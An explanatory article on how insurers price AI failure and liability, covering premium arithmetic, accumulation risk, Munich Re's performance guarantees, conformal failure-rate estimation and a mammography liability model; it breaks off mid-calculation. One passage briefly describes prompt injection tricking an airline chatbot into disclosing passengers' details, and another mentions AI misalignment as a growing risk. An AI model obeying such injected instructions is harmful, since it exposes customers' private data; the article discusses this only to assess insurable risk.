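# How insurers underwrite and price AI failure, misuse and liability

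## How an insurance price is built and which AI losses it may cover

Insurance is a contract in which an insurer promises to pay for certain future losses of a policyholder in return for a premium, a sum fixed in advance. Businesses buy it against fire, theft and lawsuits, and some have recently bought it against mistakes made by their artificial intelligence (AI) systems. *Algorithmic Insurance* (Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki, 2021) dates the first major product of this kind to 2018. Other insurers have since introduced similar products, and some have begun to exclude AI losses from their ordinary business policies.

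An underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to take on a risk, on what terms and at what price. Underwriters of car insurance can start from decades of claims. AI has produced few claims so far, so underwriters must rely on tests of the system, audits, models of what errors cost and comparisons with older technologies.

The resulting price interests people outside the insurance industry because the insurer has money at stake. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) argues that insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, while firms selling AI audits and certificates have no financial stake to match the risks they assess. The paper's lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, so the argument serves that company's interests, but insurers do have a financial incentive to judge risks accurately. This raises the questions of what an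 insurer must know about an AI system to set a price and what outsiders can learn about the risk from that price.

### From expected loss to premium

An insurer has to estimate what a policy will cost when setting its price, because it learns the actual cost only after selling the policy, sometimes years later. *Basic Ratemaking* (Werner and Modlin, 2016), a textbook for trainee actuaries, defines the premium as the sum of the losses the insurer expects to pay, the cost of handling claims, the cost of selling and running the policies, and profit.

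Expected loss has parts of its own. Exposure is the amount of insured activity, frequency is the number of claims per unit of exposure, and severity is the average cost of a claim. Suppose that 1,000 firms each run a chatbot that answers customers' questions, and that each firm has a 2 per cent chance in any year of a claim costing $200,000. The unit of exposure is one firm for one year, and

expected loss per firm = 0.02 × $200,000 = $4,000.

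An insurer that charged $4,000 would have nothing left for brokers, staff, taxes or bad years. What it adds is the loading. If 35 per cent of the premium goes to expenses, capital and profit, the $4,000 has to make up the other 65 per cent:

premium = $4,000 ÷ 0.65 ≈ $6,150.

The 35 per cent loading is a share of the final price, so the premium is higher than the $5,400 that adding 35 per cent to $4,000 would give. Across the 1,000 firms, the insurer collects about $6.15 million and expects to pay out $4 million, a loss ratio (claims divided by premiums) of 65 per cent.

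All of these inputs are harder to estimate for a chatbot than for a house. Home insurers measure exposure by the number of houses, and US workers' compensation insurers measure it by payroll. For AI, insurers usually use revenue or headcount, but a firm that summarises a few internal documents may have the same revenue as one whose software deals with every customer. Trout and colleagues prefer to measure use directly, for instance by the number of calls to the model. Insurers also can't infer the severity of losses from an error rate. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki report that a missed breast cancer leads to an average malpractice payment of close to $1 million per litigated case, while a false alarm costs about $1,200 in follow-up care. Two equally accurate systems can therefore have very different expected losses, depending on which errors they make. Past claims are useful only as a guide to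 future ones, and insurers must first adjust them for inflation, changes in the law and other differences. If a developer replaces its software every few months, this adjustment may make up most of the estimate.

The policy's terms also affect the price, even if the chatbot stays the same. A deductible is the part of a loss that the policyholder bears first, and a limit is the most the insurer will pay. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its pricing of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. If the policyholder keeps no further share of the loss, the insurer pays min(max(S − D, 0), C), where S is the loss, D the deductible and C the limit. With a deductible of $25,000 and a limit of $100,000, the $200,000 claim costs the insurer $100,000 and the firm the other $100,000. The expected payment halves, and at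 the same loading the premium drops to about $3,080.

Deductibles keep small claims from reaching the insurer. In a car-repair example in *Risk and Insurance* (Anderson and Brown, 2005), a deductible of 500 lowers the chance of a claim from 20 to 10 per cent, but the expected payment only from 750 to 650.

### Pooling, and when it fails

A single firm in the chatbot example loses either nothing or $200,000. The standard deviation of its yearly loss, a measure of how widely results vary around the average, is $28,000, or seven times the expected loss. Few firms would want to carry that risk alone. An insurer can carry 1,000 such risks because, if they are independent, above-average and below-average losses largely offset each other.

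In the theorem Anderson and Brown give, the total loss on n independent policies, each with mean loss μ and standard deviation σ, has mean nμ and standard deviation σ√n, so the standard deviation relative to the mean shrinks as 1/√n. For the 1,000 chatbots, the insurer expects 20 claims, with a standard deviation of between four and five. That is 22 per cent of the mean, compared with seven times the mean for a single chatbot. Before expenses, the premiums cover 30 claims, and the chance of more than 30 is just over 1 per cent.

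That example assumes the firms' losses are independent. Suppose instead that all 1,000 firms rent the same underlying model, and that the 2 per cent is the chance that it fails for all of them at once. The expected loss per firm is still $4,000, but the insurer now pays nothing in 49 years out of 50 and $200 million in the fiftieth, which is more than 32 years of premiums. Insurers use the term "accumulation" for many policies suffering losses from one cause.

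Reality probably lies between the two, and Xu and colleagues give a result for the mixed case. Let q be the probability that a shared failure replaces the ordinary, independent losses. As the pool grows, the variance of the average loss per policy approaches q(1 − q) times the squared difference between the mean loss in a shared failure and the mean loss in an ordinary year, rather than zero. If q is 1 per cent and a shared failure hits every firm, the expected loss rises by about half, to $5,960. The standard deviation of the average loss per firm rises from about $900 to about $19,500, and signing up more customers will hardly reduce it.

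To price the risk of bad years, actuaries often use conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization* (Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev, 2008) illustrates it with six equally likely losses, where the CVaR for the worst third is the mean of the two largest. If a chatbot firm has a 2 per cent chance of losing $200,000 in a year and otherwise loses nothing, its CVaR for the worst 5 per cent of years is (0.02 × $200,000) ÷ 0.05 = $80,000. Its value-at-risk, the loss it stays at or below in 95 per cent of years, is zero, because that measure does not include losses beyond the cut-off.

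CVaR includes the tail of the loss distribution, so it is only as accurate as the model of that tail, as Sarykalin and colleagues point out. If one claim in ten turned out to cost $2 million, the firm's CVaR would rise from $80,000 to $152,000. An underwriter with a handful of past claims could easily have seen none that large.

Rare, very large losses raise the premium because an insurer has to hold capital beyond its expected claims, commonly enough to cover a once-in-200-years loss, and whoever supplies that capital wants a return. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki therefore mark up the expected payout, then add a charge, set at the insurer's cost of capital, for the tail of payments above the expected amount. Xu and colleagues similarly add a multiple of the 95 per cent CVaR (the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases) to a marked-up expected loss.

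This example assumes that capital costs 10 per cent a year. If the chatbots fail independently, claims in the worst 5 per cent of years average just under $6 million, about $2 million above expectation, and the capital charge is roughly $200 a firm. If they share a single point of failure, claims in the worst 5 per cent of years average $80 million, and the charge is $7,600 a firm, nearly twice the expected loss. The typical chatbot is equally dangerous in both cases. An insurer that does not want to hold so much capital can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, but the reinsurer must also hold capital against those losses and charges for it.

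### Who buys, and what they do afterwards

The 2 per cent chance of a claim in the example is an average, and firms may know better than the insurer whether their own risk is above or below it. Suppose half of them have a 1 per cent chance of a claim and half have a 3 per cent chance. At $6,150, the lower-risk firms pay about double what their own risk would justify. If they leave, the insurer keeps the firms whose expected loss is $6,000, which leaves $150 a policy to run the business. Trout and colleagues think this problem, called adverse selection, is a serious danger for AI agents because two systems that look alike from outside can have very different safeguards.

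Moral hazard is the risk that a policyholder will take less care after buying insurance because it no longer bears the loss. For instance, a firm might drop the employee who used to check its chatbot's promises. A deductible reduces this risk because the firm keeps a share of each loss. The insurer can also make the human check a condition of cover, but somebody then has to verify that the check is done, and the cost of verification goes into the loading.

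### How a chatbot comes to cost its owner money

Air Canada's customer-service chatbot told a passenger about a refund policy that did not exist. A tribunal held the airline liable and made it honour the invented discount. Such a chatbot can cause a loss in several ways, and an underwriter needs different evidence for each.

A chatbot can err in normal use, as Air Canada's did. Testing can measure how often this happens, at least on questions that resemble the test. Weil, Pistillo and colleagues (2024), in *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI*, distinguish capability failures, where the system is not good enough for the job, from misalignment, where it could do the job but pursues something other than what its user wants. They expect capability failures to become rarer and milder as models improve, but think the risk from misalignment may grow.

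Someone can also misuse or attack an AI system. For example, an outsider might type instructions that trick an airline's chatbot into disclosing other passengers' details, which is called prompt injection. How often this causes losses depends on people who adapt to defences, so last year's rate may be a poor guide. The attacker is legally liable, but Weil and colleagues note that people who misuse AI may have no assets worth suing for, which raises the question of whether the developer or provider should pay instead.

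A court or regulator can then hold the firm liable. Liability makes the firm owe money for a wrong answer, but it can also arise when the software did exactly what its owner intended, as when a regulator objects to how an airline uses passengers' data. How much the firm owes depends on the law. In the United States, negligence depends on whether the firm took reasonable care, while product liability makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if it was careful. AI systems could trigger either. An underwriter might therefore know a chatbot's error rate precisely and still not know how much a wrong answer will cost.

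Insurers distinguish between first-party and liability losses across all these cases. A first-party loss is damage to the policyholder itself, such as corrupted booking records, while a liability loss is what the policyholder owes to others, such as the passenger's refund.

### Where the cover sits

An airline with such a chatbot might be covered by a performance guarantee. The vendor promises that, say, 98 per cent of refund answers will be correct and pays the airline if measured accuracy falls short. An insurer backs the guarantee. The airline can be paid without a passenger suing or anyone proving negligence. But the payment may not match what the wrong answers cost, and the guarantee would not cover a leak of passenger data unless it extended to security.

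Affirmative cover is insurance whose wording expressly includes AI losses. Under such a liability policy, if a court orders an airline to honour refunds that its chatbot made up, the insurer pays the award, and typically the legal fees, above the deductible and up to the limit. The airline can add this cover to an existing policy or buy it separately.

The company may also have AI cover it never thought about. Older policies often neither include nor exclude AI, and the losses an insurer may owe under them are called silent AI exposure. Going by *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, a guide for corporate buyers from the large insurer Chubb, the bad refund advice would probably fall under professional indemnity insurance, which covers negligent advice and services. The data leak would fall under the cyber policy, and a regulator's investigation under the policy that protects directors and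 officers. Each policy is likely to raise its own disputes, such as whether an investigation counts as a "claim". An insurer that never asked about chatbots has also charged nothing for them. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026, so most of the risk has no AI price to observe.

### Reading the price from outside

When a price exists, an outsider has to work backwards from it to estimate the expected loss. If the loading could be anything from 20 to 60 per cent of the earlier $6,150 premium, the expected loss is between $2,460 and $4,920. Competition makes the estimate less certain. For commercial policies that an underwriter prices individually, the final premium reflects market conditions as well as the risk, according to IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing*. Premiums fall when insurers have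 plenty of capital and compete for customers (a soft market) and rise when capital is scarce (a hard market), so a premium can fall by a third without any change in the chatbots it covers.

Even an exact figure for expected loss would not show whether losses are frequent and small or rare and large. A 2 per cent chance of losing $200,000 and a 0.02 per cent chance of losing $20 million both come to $4,000, but the difference matters to anyone worried about disasters. Under a policy that pays at most $1 million, a failure that does $1 million of damage costs the insurer as much as one that does $1 billion, so the premium does not reflect the extra damage. Liability premiums also leave out harm for which nobody is legally liable.

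## Testing a model to price a performance guarantee

An underwriter with no claims history for a model can still test the model. The German company Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, was the first to sell AI insurance on this basis, under the name aiSure. Its first policy, in 2018, covered an anti-fraud model, according to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that aiSure had few buyers at first and that Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team only in 2021.

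In one version of aiSure, Munich Re reimburses a vendor for what it owes customers under its performance guarantee. In another, Munich Re pays a company whose own model underperforms, such as a carmaker that uses AI for final quality checks.

### Setting the threshold and the premium

Munich Re's underwriters first review how the vendor builds and maintains the model, including whether the training data is representative and how the vendor monitors drift and handles updates. They then use records of past performance to estimate the chance that the model will fall short of the guarantee. *Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a presentation to actuaries by one of the company's underwriters, also lists stress tests and checks of how results vary over time and between subsets of the data, since an average can hide poor results in one period or subset. For example, a fraud detector that catches 99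 per cent of fraud in eleven months of the year and 87 per cent in December still averages 98 per cent.

Michael Berger of Munich Re told Computer Weekly that the approach works for any "black box" model. The underwriter needs the model's inputs and outputs but doesn't have to understand its internal workings. The vendor usually holds those records, so the process depends on the vendor sharing them.

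Prosiegel describes the insured risk as "errors above expectation". The customer accepts the expected errors, and the insurer pays only for the excess. The premium therefore depends on the gap between the model's expected error rate and the agreed threshold, and on how sure the underwriter is of the expected rate. This is why Munich Re can insure quite inaccurate models. Michael von Gablenz, the company's head of AI insurance, told the Financial Times that it would cover error rates "from very low to high" and reflect them in the premium (Lucas, *AI makes mistakes?*).

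Mosaic, a specialist insurer based in Bermuda, began offering this cover with Munich Re in February 2026. The initial maximum is 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Dennis Bertram, Mosaic's head of AI underwriting, explains in The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* that each performance threshold depends on the model and on what the vendor has promised. A property valuation model might have to come within 10 per cent of the sale price, or a fraud detector might have to catch 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions.

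Mosaic requires historical data that pair the model's predictions with actual outcomes, so a vendor of a new product with no track record may not qualify. Bertram also said that the insurance has claims experience behind it, but he gave no figures, so outsiders can't check whether past premiums matched past losses.

### Paying on a measurement

A performance guarantee pays out when a model's measured performance falls below the guaranteed level, without anyone having to prove legal liability. Suppose a vendor guarantees that its model will catch 98 per cent of fraudulent transactions, and criminals attempt 10,000 frauds in a year. The guarantee allows for 200 misses. If the model catches 9,750 frauds, it misses 250, which is 50 more than the guarantee allows.

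How the insurer calculates the payment depends on the contract. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, describes parametric triggers, under which the insurer pays a preset amount when a specified AI failure occurs. At $400 for each of the 50 excess misses, the insurer would owe $20,000 whether the criminals stole $5,000 or $500,000. Such a payment is quick and cheap to calculate. If the contract pays proven losses, someone has to add up what the criminals took and decide which 50 of the 250 missed frauds were the excess ones.

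Mosaic's product is somewhere between the two. Business Insurance's *Mosaic teams with Munich Re on AI coverage* describes it as indemnity-based but "parametric-like". A missed threshold triggers the cover automatically, but the insurer then reimburses the vendor for what it owes under its contract with the customer. Outages, data breaches and careless deployment must be covered by other policies, so the premium for the guarantee doesn't reflect those risks.

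A measured trigger also needs observable outcomes. A fraud that nobody notices looks like a legitimate purchase, so the detection rate looks too high until victims complain. A property valuation can be compared with a sale price only if the owner sells. The parties may therefore agree on the threshold and still argue about whether the model met it.

### The MKIII loan model

MKIII, a US start-up with 11 employees, is a more complicated example. Its AI model screens borrowers for credit unions and community banks. The model uses more than 4,000 variables per borrower and was trained on more than 5 million loan records, according to Munich Re's *Case Study*. Armilla, an AI insurance specialist that also sells liability cover, tested the model's accuracy, fairness and robustness. It then announced a warranty that compensates "verified losses" if the model's accuracy falls below an agreed threshold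 (Armilla AI, 2025). Munich Re also insures the model through aiSure.

Lucas reports that the insurance pays when more borrowers default than the model predicted, if the cause is "excess errors" by the model. It does not cover extra defaults caused by interest rates, economic shocks or changes in regulation. Suppose the model predicts 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, and 300 default in a year when unemployment rises. Working out how many of the extra 100 defaults were due to unemployment requires a second model, of the economy, and the insurer and the lender may not agree on one.

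*aiSure*, Munich Re's product page, describes the company's own MKIII cover more broadly, as including data drift and "shifts in borrower behavior". A recession involves such a shift. Armilla's and Munich Re's policies may have different terms, but an outsider would need to know those terms before drawing conclusions from either premium.

The credit insurance does not cover fraud. Mixides (2026), in *Munich Re and Swiss Re back Instnt and MKIII's new fully-indemnified lending*, reports that another company, Instnt, insures lenders against borrowers who never meant to repay. MKIII's chief executive, Bryan Adler, called fraud the only gap in his company's cover, although it also excludes economic shocks.

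The test data may also have a gap. Loan records show repayment only for people who received loans, but MKIII's selling point is that lenders can approve more of the people they would otherwise turn down. If the 5 million records include few borrowers like them, the model's past accuracy is a weak guide to how accurate it will be for them.

MKIII told the Financial Times that its lenders had together paid millions of dollars in premiums for tens of millions of dollars of cover. Taken at face value, those figures suggest a premium of very roughly a tenth of the maximum payout, though they are round enough to allow a wide range. Adler also said "the main value is the capital relief", meaning that insured lenders can hold less capital against their loans. A lender might therefore pay well above its expected loss, and the premium would partly reflect banking rules.

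### Estimating the failure rate

Munich Re has published some of the statistics behind its approach in *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023). Four of the six researchers worked at the company. The paper describes inverse conformal prediction, a method for estimating how often the error of a model that predicts a number will exceed a stated tolerance. The method does not assume that errors follow a bell curve or any other particular shape.

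A vendor might guarantee that its house valuations will be within $20,000 of the sale price. For a house valued at $300,000, the tolerance interval is then $280,000 to $320,000. The underwriter wants to know how often sale prices will fall outside the interval.

The underwriter first needs a calibration set: past cases with known outcomes that the vendor did not use to train the model. Suppose the set contains 999 past sales. The underwriter calculates the size of the model's error on each sale and sorts the errors from smallest to largest.

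Ordinary conformal prediction turns these errors into prediction intervals. If the next sale comes from the same source as the past ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90 per cent chance of being no larger than the 900th error on the list. An interval extending that far on either side of the valuation will therefore contain the sale price at least 90 per cent of the time. A wider interval, based on the 980th error, will contain it at least 98 per cent of the time.

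Normally the user chooses how often the interval may miss and calculates its width. Singh and colleagues start with the width, which the guarantee has already fixed, and look for the widest prediction interval that fits inside it. If 950 of the 999 errors are $20,000 or less, that is the interval set by the 950th error. It contains the price at least 95 per cent of the time, so its miscoverage, the share of cases it misses, is at most 5 per cent. With n calibration cases, of which r fall outside the tolerance, the estimated failure rate is

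α = (r + 1) ÷ (n + 1) = (49 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 5 per cent.

Counting failures alone would give 49 ÷ 999, or 4.9 per cent. In this basic case, the method amounts to counting failures and adding one.

The method is more useful when the tolerance varies. If the vendor promises to come within 10 per cent, the tolerance is $20,000 for a $200,000 house and $60,000 for a $600,000 house. The underwriter takes a sample of the houses the model will value, finds the miscoverage for each and averages the results. If it is 5 per cent for the cheaper houses and 1 per cent for the more expensive ones, and the sample has equal numbers of each, the estimate is 3 per cent. The houses in this sample don't need sale prices, so the underwriter can use a customer's current portfolio.

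The estimate is meant to be conservative, meaning no lower than the true failure rate. The prediction interval lies inside the tolerance interval, so any price outside the tolerance interval is also outside the prediction interval. The guarantee therefore can't fail more often than prices fall outside the prediction interval. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that the estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true failure rate. For a variant that retrains the model repeatedly, leaving out one training case each time, they show only that the true rate is at most twice the average estimate.

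The result holds only on average, and an underwriter has one calibration set, which may be unlucky and give too low a figure. The proof also has a gap when tolerances vary. Conformal prediction guarantees coverage at a level fixed in advance, but here the level depends on the property. Suppose cottages and flats are equally common, and the model misvalues every cottage by $10,000 but values every flat exactly. The tolerance is $5,000 for cottages and $20,000 for flats. Every cottage valuation fails, so the true failure rate is 50 per cent. The method compares both tolerances with the same pooled errors, half of them $10,000 and half zero. It estimates a failure rate of about 50 per cent for cottages and about zero for flats, which averages 25 per cent. This kind of underestimate can't happen when all cases share one tolerance and come from the same source as the calibration data.

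### When live cases differ from the test

Prosiegel distinguishes covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes, from concept drift, where the same inputs start to lead to different outcomes.

Singh and colleagues correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones. Suppose flats made up 20 per cent of past sales but will make up 60 per cent of live valuations, and the rest are houses. Each past flat then counts three times and each past house counts half. If the model misses on 10 per cent of flats and 2.5 per cent of houses, its failure rate will rise from 4 per cent on past sales to 7 per cent in use, even though it is no worse at valuing either type of property.

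To set these weights, the underwriter has to know or estimate the future mix. The past data must also include every type of case that will come up, because no weighting can correct for a calibration set without any flats.

Reweighting does not solve concept drift. If house prices fall by 15 per cent, a model trained on old prices will overvalue flats and houses alike, and reweighting old sales will not reveal this. The MKIII cover excludes economic shocks, which spares the insurer some of the changes that this kind of testing can't measure, but covering shifts in borrower behaviour would expose it to others.

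### What the experiments found

Singh and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, which let them calculate the true failure rate. They generated outcomes from two inputs and random noise. The outcomes averaged about 85, and a prediction counted as a failure if it was off by more than 10. They trained four types of model on datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases, and for each setting they randomly split the data into training and test sets 100 times.

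On average, the estimated failure rate was higher than the true one for every model and dataset size. Estimates varied less between trials with more data or a better model. They varied most in the version that sets aside a separate calibration set, because it leaves fewer cases for training. Results were similar with a tolerance of 17.5 per cent of the prediction, but the noise in the simulation had the same spread everywhere, so this did not really test the cottage problem.

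The researchers then changed the mix of inputs. All versions remained conservative under a mild shift, but the unweighted versions underestimated the risk under a strong one, while the weighted versions stayed conservative. The weighted estimates also became much more variable, and they used correct weights supplied by the researchers, which an underwriter would have to estimate. These results support the method when inputs change in a known way, but they don't come from a deployed product.

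Some of the same researchers later studied classifiers, which are models that choose between labels. *An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (Ghandwani, Sarna and colleagues, 2024) used five image datasets to compare an adapted version of the conformal method with the models' own confidence scores, which are often too high, and with standard techniques for correcting those scores. The conformal method generally did best on the three datasets with fewer labels. On the other two, the best technique was one that groups similar confidence scores and adjusts each group. Another technique was often accurate but tended to underestimate the risk, which is more dangerous for an insurer than overestimating it.

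The conformal method stayed conservative throughout the experiments, but there is no proof that it always will. Ghandwani and colleagues loosened the original rule because its estimates were far too high for classifiers. They didn't compare their method with the simplest alternative, counting errors on the calibration set, which would have been right on average because they split their data at random. Their experiments therefore don't show that an underwriter needs anything more elaborate when live cases resemble the test cases. The researchers leave drift to future work.

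### Language models

A language model's answers are harder to check than a house valuation. In Business Insurance's *AI risks measurable, often insurable* (2024), Berger suggests collecting a model's answers to a set of questions and measuring how often it hallucinates, or presents false information as true. This works if the questions resemble those customers will ask and someone can tell which answers are wrong.

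*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues, 2025), another study with Munich Re researchers, compared four ways of estimating a model's confidence in its answers, using four question-answering tasks and one open-source model. CoCoA, a hybrid method, was the most reliable overall, both at matching confidence to accuracy and at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. An underwriter could use these confidence scores to find answers that need checking, but would still need a set of marked answers from a particular product to turn the scores into a failure rate for it.

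Munich Re's white paper *Insuring Generative AI* says that performance varies too much between tasks for one general guarantee. Each guarantee instead applies to a single task, limits the topics users may ask about, and clearly defines a false answer. For instance, a guarantee for an airline chatbot's answers about refunds would give no evidence of how accurately it answers questions about visas.

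Many vendors also build on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that another company maintains and can update at any time. If that model gets worse, or Munich Re expects it to, the insurer's options include pausing the cover, changing the threshold and charging more. These terms protect Munich Re from part of the drift. But the vendor could lose its cover just as errors become more likely, and the original premium will not include the full cost of those errors.

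### Pricing a 5 per cent guarantee

An invented example shows how much these uncertainties matter. A model makes 80 errors in 2,000 tests, a rate of 4 per cent. The vendor guarantees an error rate of at most 5 per cent over the next 1,000 live cases, and the insurer pays $10,000 for each error after the fiftieth. If N is the number of live errors, then

expected payment = $10,000 × E[max(N − 50, 0)],

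where E stands for the average over all possible outcomes.

If the true rate is known to be exactly 4 per cent and errors are independent, N follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 40 and a standard deviation of 6.2. The insurer has to pay about one time in twenty, and the expected payment is about $1,650.

However, the underwriter doesn't know that the rate is 4 per cent. A model with a true rate anywhere from about 3.1 to 4.9 per cent could easily have made 80 errors in 2,000 tests. A common way to include this uncertainty is to give the error rate a beta distribution, here with parameters 80 and 1,920, so that its mean is still 4 per cent. The expected payment then rises to about $3,970, because a rate of 4.5 per cent adds more to it than a rate of 3.5 per cent takes away.

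If the error rate drifts to 6 per cent after the test, the insurer should expect to pay about $102,850.

| Error rate in use | Chance of any payment | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|
| Certainly 4 per cent | 4.9% | $1,650 |
| Estimated from 2,000 tests | 8.8% | $3,970 |
| 6 per cent after drift | 90% | $102,850 |

More testing reduces sampling error but not the risk of drift. With 800 errors in 20,000 tests, the expected payment would fall to about $1,850. An underwriter who thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that the error rate will drift to 6 per cent should double the estimate of $3,970. That probability has to come from judgement or from the record of similar models.

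The calculation also treats errors as independent, but Munich Re says on its product page that AI repeats the same mistakes until someone corrects them. Suppose the 1,000 live cases come in 200 groups of five near-identical cases, and the model gets each group either all right or all wrong. Even if the error rate is known to be 4 per cent, the expected payment rises from $1,650 to about $20,300, because a high number of errors becomes much more likely.

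The choice of threshold matters just as much. Based on the estimate from 2,000 tests and assuming independent errors, the expected payment for the same model would be about $30,000 with a guarantee of 4 per cent and only about $220 with one of 6 per cent. A much worse model, with 400 errors in 2,000 tests, would cost the insurer less than $100 on average if the guarantee were 25 per cent. A low premium may therefore reflect only a lenient guarantee.

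This kind of evidence is most useful for a narrow, repeated task with quick and observable outcomes, over a period short enough for the test to stay relevant. Even then, it gives the number of errors but not the cost of each one, which the contract in this example fixes at $10,000. Agents can fail in ways a list of questions with known answers doesn't cover, and attackers look for cases the test left out.

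Munich Re describes aiSure as suited to frequent, small losses, which testing can also measure better than rare, disastrous ones. If a model makes no disastrous error in 2,000 tests, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about one in 670, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a million uses would produce around 1,500 disastrous errors.

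## Modelling what an AI system's mistakes cost

Fifty errors in reading mammograms could cost about $60,000 if they are all false alarms, at $1,200 each, or about $50 million if they are all missed cancers that end in litigation, at $1 million each. A performance guarantee can fix the payment per error, but liability insurance pays what the errors turn out to cost. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki built a model that uses error rates to estimate a range of possible losses, then calculates a premium from those losses. The current version of their paper, updated since 2021, applies the model to AI that reads mammograms.

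### From a score to a loss

The model covers AI systems that give yes-or-no answers. These systems typically score each case, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the answer is yes. Lowering the threshold on a system that reads mammograms catches more cancers but also sends more healthy women for further tests. The operator can therefore change the expected losses a great deal without retraining the system.

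The best threshold depends on what each error costs. Suppose a false alarm costs K and a missed cancer costs L. Flagging a woman who has cancer with probability p costs (1 − p) × K on average, because the follow-up is wasted if she is healthy. Not flagging her costs p × L. Flagging is cheaper when

p > K ÷ (K + L).

If a missed cancer costs ten times as much as a false alarm, the operator should flag any woman with more than a 1 in 11 chance of cancer. An operator who just maximises the number of correct answers treats the two errors as equally bad and flags only women who are more likely than not to have cancer.

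Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki let K and L vary between scenarios, such as an ordinary year and a year of heavy litigation. In each scenario,

loss = false alarms × K + missed cancers × L.

They then look for the threshold with the lowest CVaR, here the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of scenarios. They prove that the rule above still holds if the costs from the worst scenarios replace average costs. The extra tail loss from another threshold grows at least as fast as the square of its distance from the best one.

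Worrying more about bad years doesn't always mean flagging more people. In one example, a hospital first raises its threshold, flagging fewer people to save scarce supplies. When it focuses on still worse scenarios, which are all epidemics, it lowers the threshold sharply.

### Two thresholds compared

The threshold with the lower average cost can also carry the greater risk of large claims, as an invented example shows. At threshold A, a hospital's model misses 10 cancers a year and raises 300 false alarms. At threshold B, it misses 5 and raises 900. Each false alarm costs $1,200, and one missed cancer in ten leads to a $1 million claim.

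| Threshold | Expected claims | False alarms | Expected total | Average of worst 5 per cent of years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 million | $0.36 million | $1.36 million | $3.8 million |
| B | $0.50 million | $1.08 million | $1.58 million | $3.4 million |

The last column assumes that claims arrive independently, so their number follows a Poisson distribution. Under this assumption, the hospital has three or more claims in about 8 per cent of years at threshold A, but in only 1.4 per cent at B. Threshold A costs less than B on average but more in bad years.

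B lowers the CVaR by $420,000 and raises the expected cost by $220,000. Switching to B therefore saves money only if each dollar of CVaR costs the hospital more than 52 cents a year in capital. The mammography study uses 32 cents, and at that rate switching would cost the hospital about $86,000 a year.

The ranking also depends on how often patients sue and win, even if the model's error rates stay the same. If only one missed cancer in 50 led to a claim, A would be cheaper both on average and in bad years. If one in five did, B would be cheaper on both measures.

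### The mammography study

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki model an AI that reads mammograms in two settings. In screening, it reads 50,000 a year from women without symptoms, of whom 0.8 per cent, or 400, have cancer. In diagnosis, it reads 6,000 from women with symptoms or an abnormal earlier result, of whom 15 per cent have cancer. The error rates come from formulas that relate them to the threshold, not from tests of a real product. The formulas are matched to published results for similar systems. In screening, for instance, the AI has an 85 per cent chance of giving a randomly chosen cancer case a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

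In the model, a false alarm costs $1,191 in screening and $2,516, the price of a biopsy, in diagnosis. An assumed 2 per cent of missed cancers lead to a paid claim. The base claim is $250,000 in screening and $500,000 in diagnosis, and is multiplied by a factor that varies across 1,000 scenarios. The average claim is about $608,000 in screening and $1.26 million in diagnosis, and in the worst screening scenarios a single claim costs $4 million to $8 million.

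In screening, a missed cancer costs the firm about $12,000 on average, ten times as much as a false alarm. The ratio is far below the roughly 800 implied by the headline figures because only one missed cancer in 50 leads to a paid claim. In the worst scenarios, the ratio rises to 82. An operator minimising average losses would therefore flag women with more than about a 9 per cent chance of cancer, while one minimising losses in the worst scenarios (CVaR) would flag those above 1.2 per cent.

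| Threshold chosen for | Screening: women flagged | Screening: cancers caught | Screening: extra CVaR | Diagnosis: women flagged | Diagnosis: cancers caught | Diagnosis: extra CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest CVaR | 16% | 67% | 0 | 71% | 98% | 0 |
| Lowest expected loss | 0.8% | 16% | 51% | 37% | 86% | 74% |
| Highest accuracy | 0.01% | 1% | 77% | 12% | 61% | 297% |

The first row has the lowest CVaR by definition, so the finding is how much higher the CVaR is in the other rows. The 77 per cent figure for screening comes from a comparison with the most accurate threshold, which no clinic would use. Because 99.2 per cent of the women are healthy, that threshold flags about five of the 50,000 and misses nearly every cancer.

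US screening practice, a more useful comparison, recalls 11.6 per cent of women and catches 87 per cent of cancers. The threshold with the lowest CVaR recalls more women and catches fewer cancers. This is partly because the simulated AI is weaker than current practice and would catch only 60 per cent of cancers at the same recall rate, and partly because a missed cancer costs the firm nothing unless it leads to a paid claim. At this threshold the AI misses 131 cancers a year, for which the firm expects to pay 2.6 claims. A liability premium would not reflect the harm to the other 128 or so women.

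### The premium and who gains from insurance

The insurer in the study pays for claims but not for follow-up care. It pays at most $1 million per claim and $3 million a year, the most common limits for US doctors. If patients won $2 million, $1 million and $800,000 in one year, the insurer would pay $2.8 million. A fourth claim of $500,000 would add only $200,000.

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki calculate the premium as

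premium = 1.15 × expected payment + 0.06 × (CVaR of payments − expected payment).

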